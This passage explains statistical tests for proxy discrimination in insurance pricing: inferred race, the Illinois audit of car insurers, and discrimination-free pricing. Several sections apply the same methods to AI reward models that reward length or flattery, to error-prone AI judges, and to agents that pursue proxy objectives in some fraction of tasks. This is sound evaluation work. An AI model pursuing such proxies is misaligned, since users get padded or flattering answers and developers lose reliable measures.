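Both states' approaches lean on inferred race, a probability computed from facts that the insurer already has. Colorado's draft names a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname s and first name f who lives in place g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

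The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, which the US census publishes for common surnames. The second is the share of the group that has that first name. The third is the share of the whole group that lives in that place.

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white, and that half the people with a certain surname are Black. One person with that surname has a first name shared by 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people. The person lives in a zip code that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.0001 for Black and 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.0004 for white. The second product is twice the first, so the probability that the person is Black is one third. If the same person moved to a zip code with the two shares reversed, the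 probability would rise to 89%.

The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within a racial group, which is not quite true because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. A larger worry is that the address strongly influences the formula's result, and insurers also price by address.

Regulators have used inferred race in enforcement before. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, and the Department of Justice ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers in a discrimination case that relied on inferred race. The Republican staff of a congressional committee later called the bureau's work "junk science". Studies of lending disagree about whether inferred race exaggerates gaps between groups or hides them.

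### What the errors do to a measured gap

Xin and colleagues explain how both can happen. They used voter records from North Carolina, where people report their own race when they register, and kept 1.85 million licensed drivers in 100 zip codes. They gave each driver the average monthly premium for a standard customer of the same age group, sex and zip code. The standard customer had a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so racial gaps in these premiums can arise only through location, age and sex. They then inferred each driver's race, assigned the driver to the most probable group, and compared the results with self-reported race.

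About 74% of the drivers whom the method labelled Black reported that they were Black, and 86% of those it labelled white reported that they were white. But of all the drivers who reported that they were Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and mislabelled 32% as white.

When a regression uses these labels, the coefficient for each labelled group is a weighted average of the true effects of everyone in it. Black drivers' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white drivers'. But 22% of the group labelled Black were white, and the group labelled white included 140,000 Black drivers. If each driver had paid the average for their true group, the average premium would have been $2.08 above the true white average in the group labelled Black and $0.37 above it in the group labelled white. The measured gap would then have been $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71, about a third too small.

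This mixing pulls minority groups towards the white average. Xin and colleagues prove that it always reduces the overall variation between groups when the errors balance, meaning that equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction between any two groups. They describe the errors between Black and white drivers in North Carolina as comparatively balanced, although 140,000 Black drivers were labelled white and only 82,000 white drivers were labelled Black.

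The table shows monthly gaps in dollars relative to white drivers, before any controls. The actual gap when race was inferred was $3.42, which is too large.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The mixing calculation assumes that mislabelled drivers pay the average premium for their true group, but the errors were not random. They were larger in zip codes whose racial makeup differed most from the state's, and even after allowing for this, they correlated with the part of the premium that race did not explain. This is probably because the method tends to label a Black driver in a mostly white area as white, and a white driver in a mostly Black area as Black. Since premiums were generally higher in areas with more Black residents, the first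 error removes a cheap policy from the group labelled Black and the second adds an expensive one.

Even with controls, inferred race produced a larger gap than self-reported race for Black drivers. With age and sex in the regression, the gap was $2.55 by self-reported race and $3.26 by inferred race. Adding neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment reduced the figures to $1.74 and $2.27. For Hispanic and Asian drivers, the two measures differed by only a few cents with the controls, so an insurer could not assume that the error is the same for every group.

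Errors of this size could change whether an insurer passes a limit like Colorado's. If mixing alone shrank every gap by the same proportion as it did for Black drivers, a true gap of 6% would appear as 3.9% and pass the 5% limit. If the errors inflated gaps as they did in the full comparison, a true gap of 4% would appear as 5.2% and fail. These proportions come from premiums that vary only with location, age and sex, which gives the address an unusually large role. Life insurers look mostly at individual health, so their gaps may be inflated less, but mixing would still shrink them.

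Xin and colleagues conclude that tests with inferred race are useful for diagnosis but should not serve as a definitive measure of discrimination. Other researchers calculate the range of gaps consistent with the inferred data, instead of a single figure. A trusted third party could hold customers' self-reported race and run the test without showing the insurer those answers. That would avoid the errors that come from inferring race, if enough customers were willing to answer.

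### The legal definitions applied to an AI developer

Each of these definitions would require a developer to give a different kind of proof about an AI model's objective, although no legislature wrote them for that purpose. One example is the model from the previous section, which scores a chatbot's answers and may favour lists because lists tend to appear in longer answers.

Under NCOIL's definition, an investigator would need evidence that the developers chose lists in order to reward length. Such evidence will rarely exist, because the training procedure sets the weight given to lists without anyone deciding on it. A developer could therefore pass this test even if its model always pursued a proxy. The definition may suit a court that has to assign blame, but it is of little use for finding out what a model does.

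Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires proof of dependence, which here means showing that lists were useful in training at least partly because they went along with length. "Useful" means useful for predicting the raters' choices, since that is what training rewarded. The developers have those choices on record, so they could run the control test without any data on true quality. The regression could show that lists got part of their weight from length in the training data, but not how many points a list deserves. The developers would have to use the raters' choices as the outcome, because using the finished model's scores would repeat the mistake in Colorado's second stage.

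A disparate impact test would require proof of harm and of a better available model. The harm need not fall on a protected group. It could be that users get padded answers when short ones would have served them better. The developers would then train several scoring models and check whether one is about as accurate but less influenced by length. They can do this without knowing how any of the models works inside. New York's approach of giving the search to the company makes sense here, since outsiders seldom have the data or the computing power. The test's weakness is that it depends on how the developers measure accuracy. If they measure it against raters who like long answers, the model that favours length will look more accurate, and they may wrongly reject the alternative.

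Of the three standards, disparate impact is probably the most useful to a developer deciding which model to release, because it leads to a choice between actual models. Dependence is more useful for understanding why a model went wrong.

### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Many unintended factors are harder to record than length. Developers who suspect that a scoring model rewards flattery need to know which answers flatter the user. Reading them all takes too long, so they may use an AI judge, a language model that labels the output of other models. The judge's labels then take the place of inferred race in the same calculation.

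Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are flattering and the scoring model gives flattery 10 extra points. The judge recognizes 140 of the flattering answers and misses 60. It also wrongly labels 40 of the other 800 as flattering. It is right 90% of the time, but only 78% of the answers it labels flattering are, and 7% of the rest are flattering too. The measured effect of flattery is therefore 10 × (0.78 − 0.07), or about 7 points instead of 10. A developer who had set a limit of 8 points would wrongly conclude that the model is acceptable.

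Suppose the judge tends to mistake length for flattery. Half of the answers in each group are long, but all 40 false alarms are long and all 60 misses are short. The scoring model also gives long answers 20 extra points, whether or not they flatter. The judge is still right 90% of the time, but the measured effect of flattery is now 13.8 points, because answers labeled as flattery are more often long. Length influences both the label and the outcome, as the zip code did in North Carolina.

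If the developers think of length, they can add it to the regression. That removes the inflation, but the estimate is still somewhat too low because some answers are mislabelled. A shared influence they have not thought of is more dangerous, and it is quite likely when the judge and the scoring model were trained on similar data. Both may respond to the same phrases for reasons nobody has identified.

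To correct the result, the developers would need to know both the judge's error rates and whether its errors correlate with anything else the scoring model rewards. In the first case, they could divide the result by 0.70, the factor by which mixing shrinks it, and recover the true 10 points. In the second case, the same correction would turn 13.8 into almost 20, about twice the true effect.

Unlike most insurers, developers can remedy this by having people read and label a random sample of the answers. A few hundred careful labels would show where the judge goes wrong, and the developers could also run the regression on those labels alone. The estimate would be noisier than one from thousands of machine labels, but it would not be biased by the judge's tendency to mistake length for flattery, unless the human readers make the same mistake.

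## An audit of 34 Illinois car insurers, 2026

Huang and Hooker tested whether 34 Illinois car insurers charge the same driver more in areas where most residents belong to minorities. Comparing areas doesn't require guessing anyone's race from a name, because the census publishes the racial makeup of each zip code. They also argued that the standard test for such a gap miscalculates its uncertainty.

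### One driver in 923 zip codes

The quotes come from an investigation by the news organization ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reported in 2017 that some insurers charged minority neighbourhoods up to 30% more than other areas with similar accident costs. Every quote is for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. The quotes are for liability cover, which pays for injury to other people and damage to their property.

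Each insurer quoted a price for this driver in 923 zip codes. In 104 of them, at least half the residents are not white. The audit measures each zip code's risk with a state figure, the amount that all insurers paid there on liability claims from 2012 to 2014 divided by the number of insured cars. The average quote was 35% higher in the minority zip codes than in the others ($482 versus $356), but the risk figure was only 12% higher.

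Huang and Hooker regress prices, whereas the FTC regressed claims, so their coefficients describe what an insurer charges for, not what its customers cost. The two can differ because a price also reflects competition and the insurer's estimate of how many customers will leave if it charges more. A test on prices can therefore detect a markup that a test of the insurer's cost model would miss. But prices alone are not enough to tell whether a variable predicts risk, so the audit relies on the state figure, which the insurers dispute.

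### Standard errors for a fixed algorithm

A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary if researchers repeated a study with new samples. In the usual formula, this variation comes from random noise. That makes sense for claims, since two equally risky drivers can have different luck. But a pricing algorithm normally gives the same driver at the same address the same quote every time. The residual, the difference between the actual quote and the regression's prediction, is then entirely approximation error, which arises because a simple regression cannot reproduce a complicated price list.

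The coefficients still vary between samples. Suppose an insurer's price is the square of the risk, so zip codes with risks of 1, 2 and 3 have prices of 1, 4 and 9. A line through the first two points has a slope of 3, and a line through the last two has a slope of 5. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that slopes vary in this way "even in the complete absence of error".

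How uncertain the minority gap is depends on where the regression fits badly. The usual and corrected formulas for its variance (the square of the standard error) are:

usual variance = s² / Σaᵢ²

corrected variance = Σaᵢ²rᵢ² / (Σaᵢ²)²

Here rᵢ is the residual in zip code i, and s² is the average squared residual. The minority flag is 1 for a minority zip code and 0 for any other, and aᵢ is the part of the flag that the other variables do not predict. The usual formula applies s² to every zip code. The corrected formula uses each zip code's own residual and gives the most weight to the zip codes that most affect the gap. If all the residuals are the same size, the two formulas give the same result.

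Statisticians already used the corrected formula, known as the sandwich estimator, for data in which some observations are noisier than others. Huang and Hooker's version also enlarges the residuals of zip codes with unusual characteristics, because those zip codes pull the regression towards themselves. In Illinois, the correction raised the standard error by 78% for one insurer and lowered it by 31% for another, so an auditor could not have fixed the problem by adding a safety margin. Every gap was at least seven times its standard error under either formula, so the correction didn't affect whether the gaps were detected.

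The corrected formula treats the 923 zip codes as a random sample from a larger population. If the question is only what the insurers charge in these zip codes, there is no sampling error. *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator* (2011) explains that the sandwich formula overstates the uncertainty when the inputs are fixed in this way.

### A test that an insurer passes only with evidence

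The conditional parity test checks whether groups with the same legitimate risk factors get the same average price. For each insurer, Huang and Hooker regressed the logarithm of the quote on the minority flag, the logarithm of state risk and an indicator for Chicago. If the flag's coefficient is b, quotes in minority zip codes are e^b times those in other zip codes with the same state risk and Chicago status. For State Farm Mutual, b was 0.222, so the ratio was 1.25.

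Under a significance test, an insurer with little data can pass despite a large gap, as in the first stage of Colorado's draft, and one with a lot of data can fail because of a trivial gap. Huang and Hooker use an equivalence test instead, a method from drug regulation, where a manufacturer may have to show that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in nearly the same way. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a stated tolerance. The verdict depends on the confidence interval, the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. With a tolerance of 5%, three invented insurers would get these verdicts:

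- **Pass:** the estimated gap is 2%, with an interval from 1% to 3%. A significance test would have flagged this insurer.
- **Fail:** the estimated gap is 9%, with an interval from 7% to 11%.
- **Insufficient information:** the estimated gap is 4%, with an interval from −3% to 11%. A significance test would have let this insurer pass.

An insurer whose true gap is close to the tolerance needs many quotes to pass. Under Huang and Hooker's formula, the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the true gap and the tolerance, so an insurer with a true gap of 4% would need four times as many quotes as one with a gap of 3%.

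Huang and Hooker required insurers to meet two tolerances. The first, which follows Colorado's draft, was 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The second was the 0.80 ratio used in employment discrimination law, which for prices means a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The second could never change a verdict, because a price gap below 5% is always within it.

All 34 insurers failed. Their price ratios ranged from 1.09 to 1.43. Huang and Hooker convert these into $34 to $158 a year by applying every ratio to the same average premium of $370, so the dollar figures are less accurate for insurers with unusually low or high premiums.

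Every insurer fails under the 5% tolerance, but under the 0.80 margin alone, the published intervals would give 17 passes, 9 fails and 8 verdicts of insufficient information. The paper's text wrongly states that none of the intervals comes near the upper limit. The paper also labels its intervals as 90%, but they extend about 1.28 standard errors each way, which makes them 80% intervals. Recalculating them at 90% changes none of the verdicts under either tolerance. The finding that every insurer fails therefore holds if 5% is the right tolerance, but Huang and Hooker took that figure from a regulatory proposal and leave its justification to future work.

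### The control test on prices

Huang and Hooker also ran the control test on the coefficient of state risk, comparing its value with and without the minority flag in the regression. They marked an insurer if the change was statistically significant and exceeded 10% of the original coefficient. They chose the 10% threshold themselves.

The two coefficients come from the same quotes, so they are not independent. If a sample happened to contain several expensive, high-risk zip codes, both coefficients would rise and the difference between them would barely change. If φ is the coefficient without the flag and φ′ is the coefficient with it, the variance of the shift is:

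Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

Huang and Hooker say the usual practice is to leave out the last term, the covariance, which measures how far the two coefficients move together. Leaving it out made the standard errors about twelve times as large, and none of the shifts was significant. When it was included, all 34 shifts were significant and 16 exceeded the 10% threshold. Two passages of the paper give 17 as the number of insurers that the correction reclassified or identified, but the full table supports 34 and 16.

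A control test on claims also needs the covariance term, because two regressions on the same claims would be correlated. Huang and Hooker are therefore mistaken in saying that the covariance matters because the prices are deterministic. Another problem is that their formula for the corrected variance uses the whole logarithm of the price, where the formula for the minority gap uses only the residual. Quoting prices in cents instead of dollars would therefore change the standard error but not the shift. Consistent with this, the published standard errors are nearly identical for all the insurers, although the typical residual is almost three times as large for some as for others. The exact significance levels are therefore unreliable, but the sizes of the shifts are unaffected.

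The control test also adds little to the parity test, because the shift equals the insurer's minority gap multiplied by a slope that is the same for every insurer. This follows from Cochran's formula for omitted-variable bias, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves. The slope comes from regressing the minority flag on state risk and the Chicago indicator, so it doesn't depend on prices. The published tables imply that it is about 0.092. For State Farm Mutual, the shift is 0.222 × 0.092, or about 0.020. The insurers' results are also not fully independent, since the 34 companies belong to only 15 groups and some sister companies have identical gaps.

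| Insurer | Price ratio | Gap per year | Coefficient shift | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | 1.427 | $158 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | 1.342 | $127 | 22.2% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | 1.248 | $92 | 7.4% | No |
| USAA Casualty | 1.095 | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | 1.091 | $34 | 7.8% | No |

The 10% rule flagged USAA Casualty, with a gap of $35, but not State Farm Mutual, with a gap of $92, because the threshold is a percentage of each insurer's coefficient on risk. The tables imply that when the state's measure of risk rises by 10%, the price rises by about 2.7% at State Farm Mutual but only 0.7% at USAA Casualty. The same shift is a larger percentage of a smaller coefficient, so the rule can flag an insurer mainly because its prices hardly follow the state's measure of risk.

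State risk is also an odd choice of suspect variable, because the parity test treats it as the legitimate reason for charging more. It is the auditors' own measure, not a factor in the insurers' rating manuals, and Huang and Hooker chose it because the public data contain no other candidate. If the regression included each insurer's own territory prices, they would fully explain the quotes and adding the flag would change nothing, as in the second stage of Colorado's draft. The test therefore cannot identify which of an insurer's rating variables acts as a proxy.

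### The dispute over the risk measure

James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, objected to the original investigation because it compared one driver's price with the losses of all drivers in the area. In an example from Lynch (2017), *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, people who drive a lot cost $200 a year and people who drive a little cost $100. Everyone in a white zip code drives a lot, and everyone in a minority zip code drives a little. An insurer that quotes a frequent driver $200 in both places charges the correct price, but it appears to discriminate because the quote equals the average loss in the white zip code and is twice the average loss in the minority one.

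ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles with consistent results, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017). Repeating the analysis does not answer the objection, because they still compared each profile with the same average losses. Differences in coverage could cause the same problem. The teacher's policy pays up to $300,000 per accident for injuries, while the Illinois loss data include policies with lower limits. If drivers in minority areas buy less coverage, their claims will understate the cost of insuring the teacher there.

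ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* has a better answer to the complaint that one insurer's losses may differ from the state average. It describes a California filing in which Nationwide disclosed its own losses by area. Using Nationwide's losses instead of the state's figures raised the measured gap at a Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. This evidence covers only one insurer in another state, but other companies do not publish such data.

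Random errors in the risk measure can also create a false gap. Suppose an insurer charges every zip code exactly its true cost, which averages $200 in minority zip codes and $180 elsewhere. If random errors make up half of the variation in measured cost within each group, the regression adjusts for only half of the $20 difference and leaves a false gap of $10. Such a gap cannot be larger than the difference in true risk. Measured risk was 12% higher in the minority zip codes, so random errors could perhaps explain the 9% gap at Garrison, but not the 43% gap at Metropolitan.

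Industry figures suggest that insurers do not overcharge minority areas as a whole. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) gives percentages that appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. An overcharged area should have a low loss ratio. In Chicago the figure was 55.0% for minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% for others. In the rest of Illinois it was 57.2% for minority areas and 58.5% for others, which implies that minority areas there pay only about 2% more relative to their claims. These figures cover a broad mix of customers, so they could be correct even if a careful driver with excellent credit pays too much in minority areas.

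The gaps also vary within the state. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, so ProPublica analyzed the city separately. State Farm Mutual's ratio was 0.995 in Chicago and 1.19 in the main Illinois analysis, and only eight of the 34 companies had a ratio above 1.10 in the city. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from outside Chicago, where Huang and Hooker's regression distinguishes suburbs from farming towns only by their state risk. The British study also adjusted for urban or rural location.

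Regulators in other states reached different conclusions. The Missouri Department of Insurance found that risk appeared to justify insurers' territories, but that any pricing based only on geographic risk would probably divide people by race. California's regulator ordered Nationwide and USAA to stop charging more for similar risks in minority neighbourhoods, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California Dept. of Insurance Says It Has Stopped Overcharges Exposed by ProPublica*.

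In the Illinois data, this driver would pay more in minority zip codes than in other zip codes with the same state risk. It is still unknown whether the driver would also be a greater risk there, and only the insurers have the data to find out.

### Scoring models and agents

Huang and Hooker suggest applying their methods to credit scoring, mortgage pricing and hiring. They do not discuss AI reward models or agents, but parts of the approach should apply to them too.

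A model that scores a chatbot's answers resembles a pricing algorithm, because it normally gives the same score whenever it sees the same prompt and answer. If developers regress the scores on answer length, the residuals are approximation error, so the developers need to use the corrected standard errors. They should also treat all answers to one prompt as a group, because those answers tend to have similar residuals.

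An agent that samples its actions can behave differently each time it gets the same task, whereas repeating an insurance quote gives the same result. The agent's residuals therefore include real noise as well as approximation error. The usual formula can still be wrong, because the regression may fit some tasks worse than others, but the corrected formula accounts for both. The developers can also separate the noise from the approximation error by running the agent on each task many times and averaging the results.

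The conditional parity test would compare the scores of long and short answers of equal quality. Quality ratings would take the place of state risk and cause the same difficulty. If long answers are better on average and the ratings are noisy, a scoring model that rewards only quality will appear to reward length too. Developers can reduce this noise by collecting more ratings per answer.

Equivalence testing suits both kinds of system because it stops developers from treating a small or inconclusive test as a pass. For a scoring model, they might require the whole confidence interval for the effect of length to lie within 2 points of zero. For an agent, they might require evidence that it pursues a proxy objective in fewer than 1% of tasks. Twenty runs without a failure would be far too few, since an agent that fails 1% of the time would have an 82% chance of passing all twenty. With about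 300 runs, that chance falls to 5%. The result would still apply only to tasks like those in the test. Those tasks would also need overlap, meaning that in some of them the proxy and the intended objective call for different actions.

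## Pricing without inference of the forbidden attribute

Birnbaum's advice was to include race when estimating a pricing model and leave it out when setting prices. But a formula with a coefficient for race can't produce a price until someone enters a value for race. One group of actuarial researchers has worked out what value to enter, and their idea also provides a way to measure how much any set of prices relies on guessing the forbidden attribute.

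### Why deleting the attribute fails

Write m(x, d) for the expected cost of a customer with permitted characteristics x and forbidden attribute d. An insurer that deletes d from its data and predicts cost from x alone arrives at the unaware price:

unaware price = Σ m(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over all values of d

P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with characteristics x has attribute d. The insurer never calculates this probability, but it affects the price all the same, because the average cost of customers who share x depends on how many of them have each value of d. In the running example, where cost is 100 + 40A + 10W, 80% of customers with W = 1 have the forbidden attribute, against 20% of those with W = 0. The unaware prices are therefore:

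W = 1: 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 110 = 142

W = 0: 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 100 = 108

Deleting the suspect variables as well may leave racial disparities in price, and it discards any real information those variables carry about cost. Michigan banned car insurers from using zip codes and credit scores in 2019. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* describes a later investigation that found the state's highest prices in the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents. That finding alone does not show whether the higher prices came from proxies or from differences in claims. In the running example, an insurer that deletes W too must charge everyone 125, which removes the proxy but also ignores the 10 that W really adds to a customer's cost.

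### The same weights for everyone

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, keep the full cost model, including the forbidden attribute, and replace P(d | x) with weights that do not depend on x. The simplest choice is P(d), the share of all customers who have each value of d:

discrimination-free price = Σ m(x, d) × P(d)

Half of the customers in the example have A = 1, so the prices become:

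W = 1: 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 110 = 130

W = 0: 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 100 = 120

The difference falls from 34 to 10, the amount W adds to anyone's cost. In practice, an insurer would estimate what each customer's claims would cost if the customer were Black, white, Asian and so on, and charge the weighted average. A Black customer and a white customer with the same record would then pay the same price.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented health insurer that may not use gender to set prices. Women make up 85% of its smokers but only 30% of its non-smokers, and they claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. Without gender in the data, the insurer expects 0.229 claims a year from a smoker and 0.176 from a non-smoker. If it instead averages the expected claims of men and women using the same weights for smokers and non-smokers, the figures are 0.200 and 0.184, so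 most of the apparent effect of smoking came from gender. In a larger simulation, a neural network trained without gender charged smokers extra for the cost of births, because most of the smokers were women.

The adjustment can raise the price for smokers as well as lower it. In an example that assumed most smokers were men, the unaware price understated the cost of smoking because men's lower claims partly offset it. The discrimination-free price for smokers was therefore higher than the unaware price.

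The new prices may not add up to the total cost of claims. In the first health example, they would cover only 110.77 claims, but the customers made 112. To correct this, the insurer can raise every price by the same amount or the same percentage, or change the weights. Giving women a weight of 48.3%, instead of their actual share of 44.8%, removes the shortfall. The running example has no shortfall because A adds 40 to the cost at either value of W.

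### The cost in accuracy

The economists Pope and Sydnor had proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011, as Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge, though without a probabilistic justification or a correction for the shortfall. In a linear regression, it amounts to fitting the model with A included and then entering the average of A for every customer:

price = 100 + 40 × 0.5 + 10W = 120 + 10W

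This gives 130 and 120 again. The averaging formula is more general because it also works with a neural network or any other cost model in which the effect of A varies with x.

Either version gives up some accuracy. The unaware price has the smallest average squared error of any price based on x alone, so any other such price must do worse. In the running example, the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference between price and expected cost) is 16 for the unaware price, 20 for the discrimination-free price and 23 for a flat price of 125. The discrimination-free price is exactly 20 too low for every customer with A = 1 and exactly 20 too high for everyone else.

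Competition makes this error expensive. A rival that kept the unaware prices would charge 108 to customers with W = 0 and draw them from an insurer charging 120. That insurer would be left with customers who cost 142 on average and pay 130. A rule that applied to every insurer would remove this threat, although customers could still respond by buying more or less cover. The Markup describes a study of French car insurance data in which consumers as a whole were better off when such methods applied across the market.

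### A distance from the nearest acceptable price

A regulator may want to know how far an insurer's existing prices depend on inference of race, without dictating new ones. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, start by defining the prices that they would accept as free of proxy discrimination:

acceptable price = c + Σ v(d) × m(x, d)

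The term c is a constant, and the weights v(d) are the same for all customers, are never negative and add up to at most 1. If they add up to less than 1, the price follows cost less closely and the constant makes up the difference. A flat price therefore also counts as acceptable.

The measure is the average squared difference, over all customers, between the insurer's price and the closest acceptable price, divided by the variance of the insurer's prices. In the running example, an acceptable price can include at most 10 for W. The closest acceptable prices to 142 and 108 are 130 and 120, a difference of 12 for every customer. The variance of the insurer's prices is 17², or 289, so the measure is 12²/289, or about 0.50. It is 0 for any acceptable price and can't exceed 1.

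An auditor can apply this measure to finished prices without knowing how the insurer produced them. The second stage of Colorado's draft test also used finished prices, but its coefficient shift was zero for the same insurer. The new measure instead compares prices with m(x, d), which the auditor estimates from claims and the forbidden attribute. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu) takes a related approach, splitting a price's response to one variable into a direct part and a proxy part. For W, the corresponding direct part is 10 and the proxy part is 24.

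The measure's definition gives it two weaknesses. It counts every departure from cost, whether or not race is involved. A surcharge for paying monthly would raise the score even if monthly payers cost no more than others and came equally from all groups. The measure can also miss some inference. If customers with W = 1 were slightly less likely than others to have A, the unaware price might include a charge of 6 for W instead of 10. That price would still use W to infer A, but it would score 0 because any charge from 0 to 10 is acceptable.

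To assign the effect to single variables, the researchers take the difference between each customer's actual price and the nearest acceptable one. They calculate how much of the variation in this difference each variable explains alone, and how much would disappear if they averaged that variable out while keeping all the others. Neither set of figures has to add up to the total, because rating variables overlap. Shapley values, a method from game theory, do add up to the total. The method adds the variables one at a time, records how much each one increases the explained variation, and averages these increases over every possible order.

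### Results from a real insurer

The data came from an anonymous multinational insurer that recorded customers' ethnicity but did not use it to set prices. They cover about 165,500 policy-years of car insurance from around the turn of the century. The five ethnic groups are identified only by number. Group 1 made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups. Lindholm and colleagues calculated three sets of prices, expressed as expected claim frequencies. For each set, the table gives the share of price variation that comes from differences between the ethnic groups' average prices, followed by the measure of proxy discrimination.

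| Price | Variation between group averages | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Using ethnicity | 8.92% | 0.924% |
| Unaware | 6.39% | 0.277% |
| Discrimination-free | 5.33% | 0 |

The unaware price's figure of 0.277% is small partly because the measure squares the differences. Its square root is about 5%, so the typical difference from the nearest acceptable price is about a twentieth of the typical spread in prices. The researchers judged the figure substantial after comparing it with the effect of deliberate distortions to the model. The differences were also uneven, with a sharp peak among group 1 drivers aged about 20.

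One variable, labelled "covariate 17" to hide its real name for commercial reasons, accounted for the largest part. Its third category contains 17% of group 1 and less than 2% of every other group. A regulator who knew the real name could ask whether there is a good reason to use that category in pricing, but readers of the paper can't do so without the name.

Two other variables had negative Shapley values, which the paper interprets as mitigating proxy discrimination. But under the paper's formula these values cannot be negative, because knowing one more variable never reduces the variation explained. The negative values must be approximation errors, so the small positive ones should also be read with some caution.

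### Equal average prices are a different demand

The discrimination-free prices in the table still differ between ethnic groups. Among drivers aged about 20, differences between groups accounted for around 30% of the variation in the unaware price and almost as much of the variation in the discrimination-free price. Removing proxy discrimination stops an insurer from using x to guess ethnicity, but one group can still have more of the characteristics that raise costs.

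In the running example, customers with A = 1 pay 128 on average under the discrimination-free price and the others pay 122, because W = 1 is more common among customers with A = 1. This gap of 6 compares with 20.40 under the unaware price. The difference between groups still accounts for 36% of price variation under both prices, since both depend only on W. The proxy measure falls from 0.50 under the unaware price to 0 under the discrimination-free price.

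An insurer can charge both groups the same average price and still discriminate heavily by proxy. Suppose it keeps the unaware prices and looks for a characteristic V that has no effect on cost but is found in 80% of customers with A = 0 and 20% of those with A = 1. It adds 34 to the price for customers with V and takes 17 off everyone's price. Both groups now pay 125 on average. But the insurer is using W as a proxy for having A and V as a proxy for not having it, and a customer with V pays 34 more than an otherwise identical customer without V, for no reason connected with risk.

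Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, construct a case in which the forbidden attribute has no bearing on claims once the insurer knows two permitted variables. One variable sets a customer's average claims and the other sets only how much the claims vary. Both correlate with the forbidden attribute. The obvious price, equal to average claims, involves no proxy discrimination, but it fails three well-known fairness criteria:

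- **Statistical parity:** each group has the same distribution of prices.
- **Equalized odds:** among customers with the same claims, each group has the same distribution of prices.
- **Predictive parity:** among customers who pay the same price, each group has the same distribution of claims.

The last failure is the least worrying, because customers who pay the same price have the same average claims in every group, and only the spread differs. The failure of statistical parity creates a more practical problem, because another insurer whose customers showed no correlation between the first variable and the forbidden attribute could price on that variable, while the original insurer could not. Andreas Tsanakas, one of the researchers, told The Markup that one could reasonably argue for equal averages across a whole insured population, though not within each company. Tsanakas still gave priority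 to removing proxy discrimination.

Forcing group averages together also moves prices away from individual risk. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study insurers that sort customers into price classes and then shift money between the classes. They prove that if everyone pays exactly the price of their own risk, the classes can be only so similar in group membership. They also show that, even when group membership differs between classes to the same degree under two sets of classes, one set can require much larger departures from individual risk than the other to reach the same group averages.

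### Missing data, rare combinations and causes

The most obvious objection is that an insurer can't average over race without data on race. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that needs the attribute for only some customers. The network takes x as input, estimates the cost for each possible value of d, and predicts d for customers who have not disclosed it. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when everyone's attribute was known, and much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records when many customers' attributes were missing. Insurers could offer discounts to customers who disclose the attribute.

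The June 2026 version of *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes a method that keeps the attribute from the insurer. A trusted third party holds the attribute with random noise added for privacy. The insurer sends this party its claims and a transformed version of x. The third party then fits a cost model for each group, averages the models and returns the prices. Deliberate noise should be easier to correct than the errors in inferred race, because its designers can make it independent of a customer's address.

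Rare combinations are harder to deal with. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that may not use gender but records education, with "girls college degree" as one of the categories. To price that category, the insurer needs the expected cost of a man with a degree from a girls' college, and no such men exist. The insurer could put all the weight on women, but this fails if there is also a category for boys' colleges. It could drop education, or assume that gender has the same effect whatever the college, though it could not test that assumption with any data. This overlap problem also arises in milder form wherever a group is small, because a poor estimate of m(x, d) for that group distorts the price for everyone who shares x. A price can be "discrimination-free" even if the cost model is wrong, because the name describes only how the insurer uses the model.

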